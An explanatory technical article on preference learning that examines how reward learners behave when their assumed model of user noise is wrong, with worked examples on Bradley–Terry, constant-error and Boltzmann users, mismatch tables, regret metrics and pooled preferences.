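# Testing preference learners on users they were not designed for: robustness to a wrong model of user noise

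## User models, simulated users and the mismatch test

Preference learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system infers what a person wants from their behaviour, such as which of two options they pick, how they demonstrate a task, or which search result they click. The system usually represents these preferences as a reward function, which assigns a number to every possible behaviour, with higher numbers for behaviour the person likes better. A robot or program can then look for the behaviour with the highest number.

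People misread questions and hesitate between similar options, so a preference learner needs a user model, a rule that gives the probability of each possible answer, given what the user wants. The rule built into the learner is its assumed model. If that rule is wrong, the learner can draw false conclusions from honest answers. Researchers study this problem mostly by simulation. They write a program that answers the learner's questions, making errors that the assumed model leaves out, and measure how much worse the learner does.

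### The loop of questions and answers

In interactive preference learning, the learner repeatedly asks the user a question, usually a choice between two options, and uses the answer to update its estimate of the reward function. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, describe a typical case from robotics. The robot shows the user two paths, each with measurable features. Hidden weights, one per feature, represent the user's preferences, and the user prefers the path with the lower weighted sum of features. After a fixed number of rounds, the robot plans its route with its best estimate of the weights.

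*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) ran the same loop with a neural network in place of the weighted sum. Contractors compared one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. They took three to five seconds to answer the average question, and an experiment took up between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm, which improves behaviour by trial and error, trained on the network's current reward estimate and produced new clips to compare.

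Many learners use active query selection, meaning they pick their questions based on their current estimate and their assumed user model. The assumed model therefore affects which questions the learner asks as well as how it interprets the answers.

An experiment with people cannot show directly how close a learner came to a person's true reward function, because nobody can look that function up. With a simulated user, the researcher writes down a true reward function, chooses a user model, and lets a program generate the answers, so the learner's result can be compared with the known function. Wilde and Alonso-Mora (2023), in *Do we use the Right Measure?*, give this known truth as the reason why simulated input plays such a large part in evaluating reward learning for robots. Simulation is also faster. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for reinforcement learning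 from comparisons, judged that testing candidate algorithms with real human input would be too slow.

### How simulated users answer

An error-free user picks option A over option B whenever A has the higher true reward, r(A) > r(B). Christiano and colleagues used a program that chooses this way, which they called a synthetic oracle, alongside their human contractors.

A constant-error user picks the worse option with the same probability ε however far apart the options are:

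P(user picks the better option) = 1 − ε, with ε below 1/2.

A Boltzmann user errs more often when the options are close. For a set of options C, the chance of choosing option c is

P(c) = exp(β·r(c)) / Σ exp(β·r(c′)),

where the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The rationality parameter β sets how sharply choices follow reward. At β = 0 the user chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity the user becomes error-free. With only two options the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, a logistic function of the reward difference:

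P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β·(r(A) − r(B)))).

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that the Boltzmann formula can cover many kinds of feedback besides comparisons. A demonstration becomes a choice among all the trajectories the person could have shown, and switching a robot off becomes a choice between stopping it and letting it continue. In each case the learner applies Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior probability of each candidate reward function by the probability that a user with that reward would have made the observed choice, and then rescaling. Jeon and colleagues also justify the formula as the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that adds the fewest further assumptions, for a person whose choices fall short of the best reward by a given amount on average.

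The table gives the chance of picking the worse option under each kind of error, calculated from the formulas above.

| User | Reward gap 0.1 | Gap 1 | Gap 3 | Gap 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Constant-error, ε = 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1 | 47.5% | 26.9% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| Boltzmann, β = 1, with 10% random answers | 47.8% | 29.2% | 9.3% | 5.6% |

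The last row is a mixture that Christiano and colleagues built into their learner. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers uniformly at random, reasoning that human error does not fall to zero when one clip is obviously better. Half of the random answers are right by luck, so the error rate levels off at 5%.

In the Bradley–Terry formula, only the product of the parameter β and the reward difference matters, so doubling every reward and halving β doesn't change the predicted choice probabilities. A learner that is free to rescale its reward function can therefore compensate for a wrong β. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) relies on this when it fits a noisy model to noiseless answers, because a large enough reward scale makes the noisy model almost deterministic. A wrong β does harm when the reward scale is constrained, for instance by a prior over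 the weights or a finite list of candidate rewards.

Some simulated users depart from these formulas in ways that have little to do with random noise. Lee and colleagues defined three that later work has borrowed. A myopic user gives more weight to the end of a clip. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, reward collected ten steps before the end counts for about a third as much as reward collected in the last step. A skipping user declines to answer when neither clip reaches a reward threshold. A user who can answer "equally good" does so when the two totals differ by less than a threshold, and the learner records half a vote for each clip. These users can be perfectly consistent, so asking again does not always help; a myopic user with infinite β gives the same wrong answer every time. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) still adapts this set of users at two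 levels of severity, and its user who makes plain mistakes has 10% or 20% of answers flipped.

### Four ways for the assumed model to be wrong

The assumed model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters reproduces how the feedback arose, or when the learner fixes a parameter at the wrong value. Misspecification can enter at four places.

The simplest case is a wrong parameter value in a correct formula. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, point out that earlier work often left β out, which amounts to setting it to 1, or used a single value for every type of feedback, although demonstrating a task can be much harder than comparing two attempts at it. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) tested a case of this kind with a learner that asks about individual features as well as whole options. The learner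 used a fixed β for the feature answers, and the simulated users were noisier or more accurate than that β implied. Its performance ranged between that of a learner that asks only for comparisons and that of a learner with error-free users.

A wrong shape of noise is harder to correct because no parameter value fits. A constant-error user regularly errs on obvious pairs, which a Boltzmann user with a high β almost never does. Lowering β makes these errors more likely, but the model then predicts many more errors on close pairs than the constant-error user makes. Wilde and colleagues deliberately set up the reverse mismatch, with a learner that assumed a constant error rate and a simulated user that erred more often the more similar the two paths were.

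The learner may also have a wrong model of what the user values. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, give the example of a person who wants a robot arm to carry cups close to the table. The robot's designer did not anticipate that a person might care about distance to the table, so the robot attributes the person's pushes to something else. Keeping a full probability distribution over hypotheses does not help, because the distribution only ranks the hypotheses against one another, on the assumption that one of them is right.

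A user model can also be wrong in subtler ways than missing a feature. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* contrasts two accounts of how people compare clips, one based on how much reward each clip collects and the other on how far each clip departs from the best available behaviour. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* (2026) pairs a simulated user who adds up weighted objectives with a learner that assumes a Chebyshev utility, in which the score is determined by the worst-served objective.

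Lastly, the learner may be wrong about which options the user considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging because they never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs infers that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts. Comparisons carry less of this risk because the learner shows the user both options. Jeon and colleagues warn that demonstrations carry more of it because the user is never shown the set of alternatives.

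These four mistakes are distinct on the designer's side, but they can look alike in the data, and the remedy that Bobu and colleagues propose depends on this. Their robot estimates β together with the reward, and when no hypothesis explains the person's input well, the estimate of β is low for all of them. Someone who wants something the robot has no concept for therefore looks like a very noisy user. They concede that a hypothesis may still fit a few inputs tolerably well, in which case the robot mistakes a missing concept for slight noise.

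### When the simulator and the learner share a model

The easiest simulated user to write is one that follows the learner's own assumed model. Christiano and colleagues noted that Wilson and colleagues (2012) generated synthetic feedback from the same Bayesian model they used for learning. More recently, *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) states that its simulated human also follows the learner's model, in this case Bradley–Terry, with β fixed at 1 and unknown to the learner.

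A test like this removes the hardest part of the problem. The learner's formula already allows for every error the user makes, in the right proportions, so more data will tend to correct for those errors. That may not hold with a real user. Researchers who reconstruct physical objects from measurements call this kind of test an "inverse crime". Wirgin's *The inverse crime* traces the phrase to the mathematicians Colton and Kress, who used it for generating synthetic data and inverting it with the same model, and who warned that success in such an inversion is trivial.

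Wirgin disagrees in part. In one of his examples, the task is to locate a flat mirror from a single reflected wave. Even when the same model generates and interprets the data, the equation has infinitely many evenly spaced solutions. The matched test reveals this ambiguity and helps identify the remedy, which is to measure at a second frequency. The same argument applies to preference learning. If a learner cannot recover the reward from a user who behaves exactly as it assumes, its questions are too few or too uninformative, and no test on stranger users is needed to show this. Failing a matched test is therefore strong evidence against a learner, though passing one is only weak evidence in its favor. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* also uses matched tests. Each of its two preference models first learns from data that it generated itself, before human data are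 used.

In spoken dialogue systems, a learned strategy's score can depend heavily on which simulated caller is used to test it. The learner develops a strategy for talking to callers, such as when to confirm a flight date, by practising on a simulated caller. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann, Stuttle and colleagues trained three simulated callers on the same 697 real dialogues and learned a strategy with each. The crudest caller was a "bigram" model, whose replies depend only on what the system has just said. The strategy learned from it scored 129.9 points when tested with that same model, well above the 108.2 of the best hand-written system, but only 62.9 with the most sophisticated caller. Schatzmann and colleagues liken evaluation on the training simulator to testing a model on its training data. Strategies learned from the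 better callers still did well with the bigram model.

### The table of learners by users

A mismatch test runs a learner that assumes one user model on feedback generated by another. The results fit naturally in a table with a row for each learner and a column for each user. The learners should differ only in the user model they assume. In the invented example below, each entry is the regret, which is how much worse the learned behaviour is than the best behaviour, judged by the user's true reward.

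| Invented regrets | User A | User B |
|---|---|---|
| Learner A (assumes user A) | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| Learner B (assumes user B) | 0.09 | 0.10 |

The effect of a wrong user model is the regret of a learner with that model minus the regret of the same learner with the right model, on the same user, so the comparison goes down a column. On user B, learner A has a regret of 0.12 and learner B, which has the right model of that user, has a regret of 0.10. The effect of the wrong model is therefore 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02. The difference along the first row is larger, at 0.12 − 0.05 = 0.07, because user B is harder to learn from even with the right model, which accounts for the other 0.05.

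Lemon and Liu (2007), in *Dialogue Policy Learning for combinations of Noise and User Simulation*, published a table of this form. They combined two simulated callers with two levels of speech-recognition noise. The cooperative caller answers much as people did in recorded dialogues, while the uncooperative one picks among all possible replies with equal probability. Each entry is the average reward over 1,000 test dialogues, and here higher is better.

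| Training condition | Tested: cooperative, low noise | Tested: cooperative, high noise | Tested: uncooperative, low noise | Tested: uncooperative, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative, low noise | 73.66 | 49.64 | 23.67 | 9.99 |
| Cooperative, high noise | 74.72 | 50.08 | 27.84 | 14.40 |
| Uncooperative, low noise | 54.86 | 21.07 | 37.62 | 8.93 |
| Uncooperative, high noise | 54.48 | 25.36 | 39.37 | 10.22 |

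The change in a strategy's reward between conditions can overstate or understate its loss from mismatch, which is how far it falls short of the strategy trained for the new conditions. The strategy trained on cooperative callers in low noise drops from 73.66 to 9.99 with uncooperative callers in high noise, but the strategy trained for those conditions earns only 10.22, so the loss from mismatch is 0.23 points. The strategy trained on uncooperative callers in low noise drops by 16.55 points with cooperative callers in high noise, where its loss from mismatch is 29.01 points.

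Lemon and Liu expected the best score in each column to belong to the strategy trained in that column's conditions, but this was true in only one of the four columns. Training with cooperative callers in high noise gave slightly better results in low noise than training in low noise did, and the difference was statistically significant. The cost of mismatch can therefore be negative. Freedman and colleagues allow for this in their measure, which they call regret. It compares a learner that has the wrong model with one that has the right model, so it corresponds to the cost of mismatch. When evidence is limited, a false assumption can happen to push a learner toward the true reward.

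### Making error rates comparable

If a learner does worse with a constant-error user than with a Boltzmann user, the reason may be how the errors are distributed across pairs, or the constant-error user may simply have made more of them. To separate these explanations, the researcher has to give both users the same overall error rate. This is awkward because the researcher has to measure the Boltzmann user's error rate, which depends on β, the scale of the rewards, and which pairs the learner asks about. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), for example, drew 300,000 labels from a Bradley–Terry model and found that 33.6% differed from the noiseless answer.

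Finding noise settings that produce a target error rate takes some trial and error. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), which learns from groups of simulated users, draws β between 0.1 and 10, adds mild short-sightedness, and flips up to 20% of the answers. These settings produce error rates mainly between 15% and 40%, close to the 12% to 37% that an earlier study observed in people.

Active query selection upsets any such calibration. A Boltzmann user with β = 1 errs on 4.7% of pairs whose rewards differ by 3 and on 37.8% of pairs whose rewards differ by 0.5. Two learners querying the same user can therefore face very different amounts of noise if one selects mostly close pairs and the other mostly clear ones. A researcher can equalise the error rates on a fixed pool of questions and then report the error rate on the questions each learner asked. Even at equal rates, the errors are not equally serious,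 because the Boltzmann user's mistakes cluster on near-ties, where choosing the wrong option loses little reward, while the constant-error user also errs on clear pairs.

Many experiments skip this step. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) compares a Boltzmann user with β = 1 to a user who flips 10% of answers, the same two settings that Lee and colleagues use. Any difference in results between these users could reflect both how often they err and what kind of errors they make.

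### Baselines

The meaning of a loss in performance depends on the baseline used for comparison. Ghosal and colleagues tested three versions of one learner on the same simulated users. One used the default β of 1, one used the true β, and one estimated β from a short calibration phase in which the user answered five questions for each of four known reward functions. The difference in performance between the first two is the loss due to mismatch in the strict sense, and the third shows how much of that loss a short calibration can recover.

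Lee and colleagues divide each learner's result by that of a reinforcement learning agent trained on the true reward, which measures all the performance lost by learning from comparisons instead of the true reward. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* uses an error-free user as the baseline, which measures the combined harm from noise and from the wrong noise model. Neither baseline shows how much a better user model would help.

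Bartoš, Pawel and Siepe (2025), in *Living Synthetic Benchmarks*, argue that researchers who design both a statistical method and the simulated data for judging it are under pressure to choose data that suit the method, and are often less skilled at tuning its rivals. *Pitfalls and potentials in simulation studies* (2022) warns that such choices allow spurious claims of superiority for any method. Both works concern statistics in general, but the warning applies well to preference learning, where whoever designs a learner usually writes the simulated user too. Bartoš and colleagues propose shared collections of data generators, maintained separately from the methods. They add that systematically varying the generators' assumptions works as a sensitivity analysis. A table of learners by users is a small version of such an analysis.

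### Scoring by parameters or by behaviour

Parameter error measures how far the learned reward function lies from the true one. When both are lists of weights, the usual measure is alignment, the cosine of the angle between the two lists, which equals 1 for a perfect match. Wilde and colleagues convert it to an error between 0 and 1 by taking half of (1 − alignment). Regret looks at behaviour instead. The robot plans with the learned weights w′, and the user's true weights judge the result:

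regret = R(best trajectory for the user) − R(trajectory planned with w′),

where R is the true reward. A relative version divides this difference by the best achievable reward, when rewards are positive.

Estimates with similar parameter error can lead to very different behaviour, and so to different regret. In a small example by Wilde and Alonso-Mora, a vehicle trades path length against jerkiness, and the user weights both at 0.5. One estimate has weights of 0.4 and 0.6, the other 0.6 and 0.4, and both have an alignment of 0.98 with the user's weights. On the first task, the first estimate has a regret of 0.08 and the second 0.52. On a second task with a different goal, their regrets are 0.17 and 0, so the estimate that is better on one task can be worse on the next. Across randomly generated planning problems, Wilde and Alonso-Mora found only a loose relation between alignment and reward.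 A mismatch test scored by regret therefore needs several tasks, preferably including some not used for learning.

Reward functions represented by neural networks have no short list of weights to compare. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced EPIC, a distance that compares two reward functions directly, without training an agent on each, and showed that a low distance from the true reward predicts low regret. Researchers also use predictive scores, such as the share of held-out comparisons that the learned reward gets right. *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021) points out that one such score, the log-likelihood of the user's answers, does not require the true reward. It therefore works in studies with people, though its value has no direct meaning in terms of behaviour.

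Predictive scores can be misleading in a mismatch test. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, learners trained on answers from a Boltzmann user or a skipping user predicted held-out comparisons at least as well as a learner trained on answers from an error-free user, but the resulting behaviour was far worse. EPIC was also misleading when computed on the situations in the training data, where it placed the faulty rewards closer to the true reward than the reward learned from the error-free user. The faults appeared once reinforcement learning led the agent into situations that the comparisons had not covered. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that a low error on the data distribution does not guarantee low regret. A study that reports only prediction accuracy could therefore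 find no effect of mismatch even when mismatch makes behaviour much worse.

### Two meanings of robustness

Papers on preference learning use "robust" in two senses. In the first, a learner is robust if the right user model would hardly improve its performance. *Active Preference Learning over Latent Preference Archetypes for Many-Objective Bayesian Optimization* uses this sense when it reports that a learner with the wrong number of user types ends up close to one with the right number. In the second, a learner is robust if it performs well in absolute terms on many different users. Lee and colleagues use this sense when they score algorithms on a range of simulated teachers without comparing them to a learner built for each teacher's errors.

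A learner can have either property without the other. One that ignores all feedback has a cost of mismatch of zero but is useless for every user. In the invented table above, learner A has the smaller cost of mismatch (0.02 against 0.04) and the lower average regret, but learner B has the better worst case (0.10 against 0.12). The cost of mismatch is the figure needed to decide whether to invest in a more realistic user model. Someone choosing a learner for users whose errors are unknown needs the absolute figures instead, and may reasonably prefer a learner that is not the best on any of them. Bartoš and colleagues similarly argue that a statistical method that performs adequately across the relevant settings can be worth more than one that performs best in a single setting.

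## What a learner of comparisons infers when its user model is wrong

When its user model is wrong, a preference learner's estimate still converges as answers accumulate, but often to the wrong value. That value can be worked out with classical statistics.

### Where the estimate settles

Many preference learners use maximum likelihood, which means choosing the parameters that make the observed answers most probable. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016), a set of lecture notes, gives a short argument for what happens when no parameters are right. As data accumulate, the average log-likelihood per answer approaches its expected value under the process that really generates the answers. That expected value equals a constant minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities lie from the true ones. With enough data, maximising the likelihood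 therefore amounts to minimising the divergence. For a choice between two options, where the user picks the first with probability p and the model predicts q, the divergence is

D(p‖q) = p·ln(p/q) + (1 − p)·ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

It is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. It grows without limit as the model's probability for one answer approaches 1, if the user sometimes gives the other.

Halbert White's *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models* (1982) shows that when the model is wrong, the maximum likelihood estimate still converges to a well-defined limit, which may or may not match the true values of the parameters of interest. The standard significance tests become invalid, so a misspecified learner's estimates of its uncertainty can also be wrong.

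Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, proved that Bradley–Terry training minimises the average divergence over pairs, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data. If the model is right, it can bring the divergence to zero on every pair, so the weights don't matter. A wrong model generally has to fit some pairs less accurately to fit others better, and the weights determine which. The learner's inferences then depend on which questions it asked, which is a particular concern for learners that choose their own questions.

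*Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) defines an estimated quantity as well specified if its target does not depend on where the data come from.

### Three items and a constant-error user

Suppose items A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 5 to a constant-error user with ε = 10%. A learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry model sees all three pairs equally often. The user is just as reliable on A against B as on B against C, so the learner infers the same gap g for both. It then expects a correct answer with probability σ(g) on those two pairs and σ(2g) on A against C, where σ is the logistic function. At the best fit, each item's predicted wins equal its actual wins. Item C wins 90% of its comparisons with each of the other two, so

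σ(g) + σ(2g) = 0.9 + 0.9,

which gives g ≈ 1.63. The learner predicts 83.6% correct answers on the two neighbouring pairs and 96.3% on A against C, while the user gives 90% on all three.

The learned order is right, but the true gaps are 1 and 4. The error in the gaps matters when a decision involves risk. The learner is indifferent between B for certain and a coin toss between A and C, because it assigns both a value of 1.63. By the user's own values, the coin toss is worth 2.5 and B only 1.

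Other sets of questions lead to other answers from the same user:

| Pairs shown, in equal shares | Learned values of A, B, C | B or the coin toss? |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 0, 1.63, 3.27 | Indifferent |
| A–B and B–C | 0, 2.20, 4.39 | Indifferent |
| A–B and A–C | 0, 2.20, 2.20 | B |
| A–C and B–C | 0, 0, 2.20 | Coin toss |
| (True values) | 0, 1, 5 | Coin toss |

The figure 2.20 is ln 9, the natural log of the 9-to-1 odds in the user's answers. A learner that sees only comparisons of A with B and A with C rates B and C as equal, although the user would pick C over B nine times out of ten.

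In each of the three rows with two pairs, the model fits the answers perfectly, so no check on those answers could reveal that it is wrong. *Models as Approximations I* (2014) describes the same difficulty in ordinary regression. A straight line fits a curve well over a narrow range, and two studies that cover different ranges can report different slopes even if both calculations are correct.

The mismatch causes only some of this damage. A constant-error user's answers contain no information about spacing, so even a learner with the right user model would learn only the order and have to take the spacing from its prior. It also couldn't rank B against C after seeing only A–B and A–C comparisons. The Bradley–Terry learner goes wrong by treating the user's error rate as a measurement of spacing.

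With a fourth item, this can make the learner's ranking wrong, and more answers in the same proportions will not correct it. Suppose D is worth 6, and the learner asks about A–B, B–C and A–D equally often but about C–D only a tenth as often as each of the others. With unlimited data, it puts C at 3.45 and D at 2.98, even though the user picks D over C 90% of the time. This happens because the model adds up the gaps along a chain of comparisons, and C is two steps above A while D is only one. A learner that assumed constant errors would rank the items correctly, because the true order contradicts fewer answers than any other.

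### When comparisons fit the Bradley–Terry model

Pukdee and colleagues also ask which sets of answer probabilities a Bradley–Terry model can reproduce. Their condition implies that the odds of C over A must equal the odds of C over B times the odds of B over A. The constant-error user fails this test because their odds of C over A are 9, while the model requires 9 × 9 = 81. A researcher can run the same test on a real user if they can ask about all three pairs enough times to estimate the odds.

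Pukdee and colleagues' second condition is that, for each prompt, one process draws the preferred responses and another independently draws the rejected ones. The answer probabilities then fit a Bradley–Terry model exactly, and a response's score is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability of being drawn as a preferred response and its probability of being drawn as a rejected one. The condition fails badly when somebody writes the preferred response by editing the rejected one, because the two then depend on each other. They think the model is likely to be misspecified for such datasets, though they concede that independence is hard to test on high-dimensional data such as text.

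A small simulation with 16 items and a known score function tested which scores the learner settles on. One dataset followed the Bradley–Terry model. The other used answer probabilities that no Bradley–Terry model fitted, but the closest Bradley–Terry model was the same for both datasets. With 128 comparisons, the learned scores were about 0.25 away from that model's scores on either dataset. With 131,072 comparisons, the distance fell to 0.10 on the Bradley–Terry data and 0.07 on the other.

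The error in predicted answer probabilities, however, fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points on the Bradley–Terry data but only from 10.2 to 6.6 on the other dataset. Much of the remaining error comes from the model, and no amount of data would remove it. The experiment confirms the theorem but cannot show how harmful misspecification is, because the researchers designed it so that the closest model kept the original scores.

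The choice of pairs matters even when the user model is right, but then it affects how fast the learner gets to the truth. Pukdee and colleagues measure this with a quantity they call connectivity, which is low when two candidate score functions can agree on nearly all the pairs in the data and still differ widely on the cases of interest. In their simulations, connectivity and accuracy were both low when the rejected items were nearly all very bad or nearly all very good.

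They found a similar pattern in real data. They trained reward models on four public datasets and tested every model on comparisons from one of the four, UltraFeedback. The model trained on UltraFeedback reached 82% accuracy. The two datasets with the lowest connectivity to the test comparisons both focus on safety, and models trained on them reached 74% and 75%.

Changing what the learner estimates can remove the dependence on question frequency. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) first estimates the answer probability for each pair, without assuming a Bradley–Terry model, and then computes scores from those probabilities by a fixed formula. One such formula is the Borda score, an item's average chance of beating each of the others. For the constant-error user, A, B and C have Borda scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, however often the learner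 asked about each pair, provided it asked about all of them. The scores are still evenly spaced, because this user's answers don't depend on how much better one item is than another.

### A learner that expects constant errors

In the reverse mismatch, the learner assumes that every answer is correct with probability 85%, but the user is a Boltzmann user with β = 1. Suppose two hypotheses agree on the size of the gap between two options but disagree on which option is better. After each answer, the learner multiplies the odds of the hypothesis that the answer supports by 0.85/0.15 ≈ 5.67. The correct factor for this user is exp(gap), which is 1.11 for a gap of 0.1 and 148 for a gap of 5. The two factors match only at a gap of about 1.73, so the learner gives too much weight to answers about pairs with smaller gaps and too little to answers about pairs with larger ones.

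False confidence builds up quickly on close pairs. Under its assumed model, a learner that stops asking once its odds reach 32 to 1 (97% confidence) stops as soon as one option is two answers ahead. With a gap of 0.1, the user picks the better option only 52.5% of the time, and the learner ends up 97% confident of the wrong option in 45% of cases. With the right model, it would need a lead of 35 answers. With a gap of 5, one answer is enough, so the learner's second question is unnecessary.

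These mistakes on near-ties do more harm when options share features, because an answer about one pair then changes the learner's beliefs about others. Two mistaken answers on close pairs can outweigh one sound answer on a clear pair, since the learner assigns odds of 32 to 1 to the two mistaken answers combined and 5.67 to 1 to the sound one. The correct odds are about 1.2 to 1 for the two answers on close pairs and 148 to 1 for the answer on the clear pair.

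In the long run, this mismatch does less harm than the reverse one. A learner that assumes a constant error rate scores a candidate reward function only by how many answers it contradicts. A single Boltzmann user is right more than half the time on every pair with a real difference, so over many answers the true order contradicts the fewest, whichever questions the learner asks. The learner therefore eventually finds the order of the user's preferences, as long as its candidates include the true reward function. The Bradley–Terry learner in the four-item example has no such guarantee with a constant-error user. But a person is willing to give only a few dozen answers, so the early overconfidence may matter more than the eventual result.

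### A wrong β on its own

If the user's answers do follow the Bradley–Terry formula and only β is wrong, the consequences are milder. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, write the estimated gap between two options as

estimated gap = (1/β) · ln(W / (d − W)),

where one option wins W of d comparisons by the same user. A learner that assumes β = 2 for a user whose β is really 1 therefore halves every gap. If such a user values A, B and C at 0, 1 and 5, the learner ends up with 0, 0.5 and 2.5. The ranking survives, and the learner still prefers the coin toss to B.

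Halving the rewards does harm when the learner weighs them against a quantity that is not halved, such as a cost. Suppose obtaining C costs 3 and obtaining B costs nothing. After the cost, C is worth 5 − 3 = 2 to the user, which is more than B. The learner values C at 2.5 − 3 = −0.5 and chooses B.

A trade-off of this kind is part of the usual way of training language models on human comparisons. Developers reward the model for responses that score well and penalise it for drifting away from a reference model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, give the known solution to this problem. The best policy produces response y with probability proportional to

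π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ),

where π_ref is the reference model's probability, r is the reward and λ is the strength of the penalty. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. Take two responses that the reference model produces equally often, with a true reward gap of 1 and λ = 1. The better response should appear 73% of the time. If a wrong β doubles the learned gap it appears 88% of the time, and if a wrong β halves the gap, 62%. A developer who tunes λ by looking at the resulting behaviour will correct for this without ever learning that β was wrong.

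A wrong β causes a more lasting error when the reward scale is limited. Aiyer and Shao study utilities between 0 and 1, so no gap can exceed 1, and the natural estimator cuts larger estimates down to 1. This causes a bias even when β is right. When the true gap is 1, the cut removes chance overestimates but leaves underestimates, and the resulting bias shrinks only in proportion to 1/√d. If the assumed β is half the true one, the estimator turns gaps of 0.6 and 0.9 into 1.2 and 1.8, then cuts both to 1. The learner then cannot tell the two gaps apart, however many comparisons it collects.

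Letting β vary from pair to pair gives the model too much freedom, even though people do find some comparisons harder than others. The constant-error user's answers fit the true values 0, 1 and 5 perfectly if β is 2.20 for A–B, 0.55 for B–C and 0.44 for A–C. They fit the values 0, 4 and 5 equally well if the first two settings of β are swapped. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that, with a free β for each pair, every reward function that orders the compared pairs correctly fits the data. If users may also lean toward one option by default, regardless of its reward, then every reward function fits, including those with the wrong order. A larger neural network or more comparisons of the same sort cannot show which reward function is right, so the learner needs some outside restriction on how β and the defaults vary.

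### One reward function for users with different tastes

Preference datasets often pool answers from many people. Shirali and colleagues prove that even if each person follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly, the pooled answers generally do not. A learner that fits a single reward function to the pool treats differences in taste as noise. Research on this problem commonly aims to recover the average of everyone's utility.

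*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) shows how far a pooled learner's reward can be from users' average utility. In its example, users choose between an option and a fallback that everybody values at 0. A majority value the option at 1, and the rest value it at −M. With a 70% majority and M = 10, the option's average utility is 0.7 − 3 = −2.3, so the fallback is better for the group. But the majority choose the option 73% of the time and the minority almost never do, so 51.2% of all answers favour it and the learner gives it a positive reward. Raising M lowers the option's average utility without limit but hardly changes the answers, because the minority already reject it nearly every time.

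Aouad and colleagues also work out the bias when utilities are weighted sums of features and the feature differences between options are normally distributed. The pooled learner recovers a weighted average of the users' preference weights. Each user counts in proportion to the average of p(1 − p), where p is the user's probability of picking the first option. Because p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an undecided user and about 0.01 for one who is 99% sure, users with the firmest preferences count least.

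The mix of questions matters here too. In an example by Shirali and colleagues, two equally common types of user value three responses as follows:

| Response | Type A | Type B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

With enough data, the learner ranks the responses by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. When response 3 makes up 2% of the alternatives and the other two appear equally often, the learner correctly prefers response 2. At 4%, it switches to response 1. The users' noise level can also change the ranking. When all three responses appear equally often, the learner wrongly ranks response 1 first if β = 1, but correctly ranks response 2 first if users are noisier, with β = 1/2. Strong preferences have more influence when users are noisier because choice probabilities are further from 0 and 1, where strengthening a preference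 barely changes them.

Aouad and colleagues propose a remedy called the sign estimator, which minimises the number of answers that the reward function contradicts instead of maximising the Bradley–Terry likelihood. A learner that assumes a constant error rate does the same thing, so the sign estimator amounts to deliberately using a cruder user model. It works if tastes are symmetric, meaning that each deviation from the average utility is as common as the opposite deviation. More than half of the answers on a pair then favour the option with the higher average utility, so following the majority on each pair recovers the right order.

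In a small example from the same work, half of the users have weights (2, −1) on two features, and the other half have (0, 1). The average is (1, 0), so the group is indifferent to the second feature on average. The pooled Bradley–Terry learner gives that feature a positive weight, and its estimate is about 13 degrees away from the correct direction, because users of the first type have stronger preferences and count for less. The sign estimator recovers the direction exactly with enough data.

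Symmetry is a strong requirement, and the option that 70% of users like mildly and 30% detest violates it. The sign estimator fails in that case, as the Bradley–Terry learner does, because 51.2% of the answers favour the wrong choice. Gölz and colleagues had already shown that no method can recover average utility in general from one anonymous answer per person.

The sign estimator also has practical drawbacks. Its error shrinks with the cube root of the number of answers, so halving the error takes about eight times as much data. Minimizing the exact count of contradictions is computationally hard, so Aouad and colleagues replace the count with a smooth approximation that they sharpen during training. The usual convex approximation, logistic loss, would turn the estimator back into the Bradley–Terry learner.

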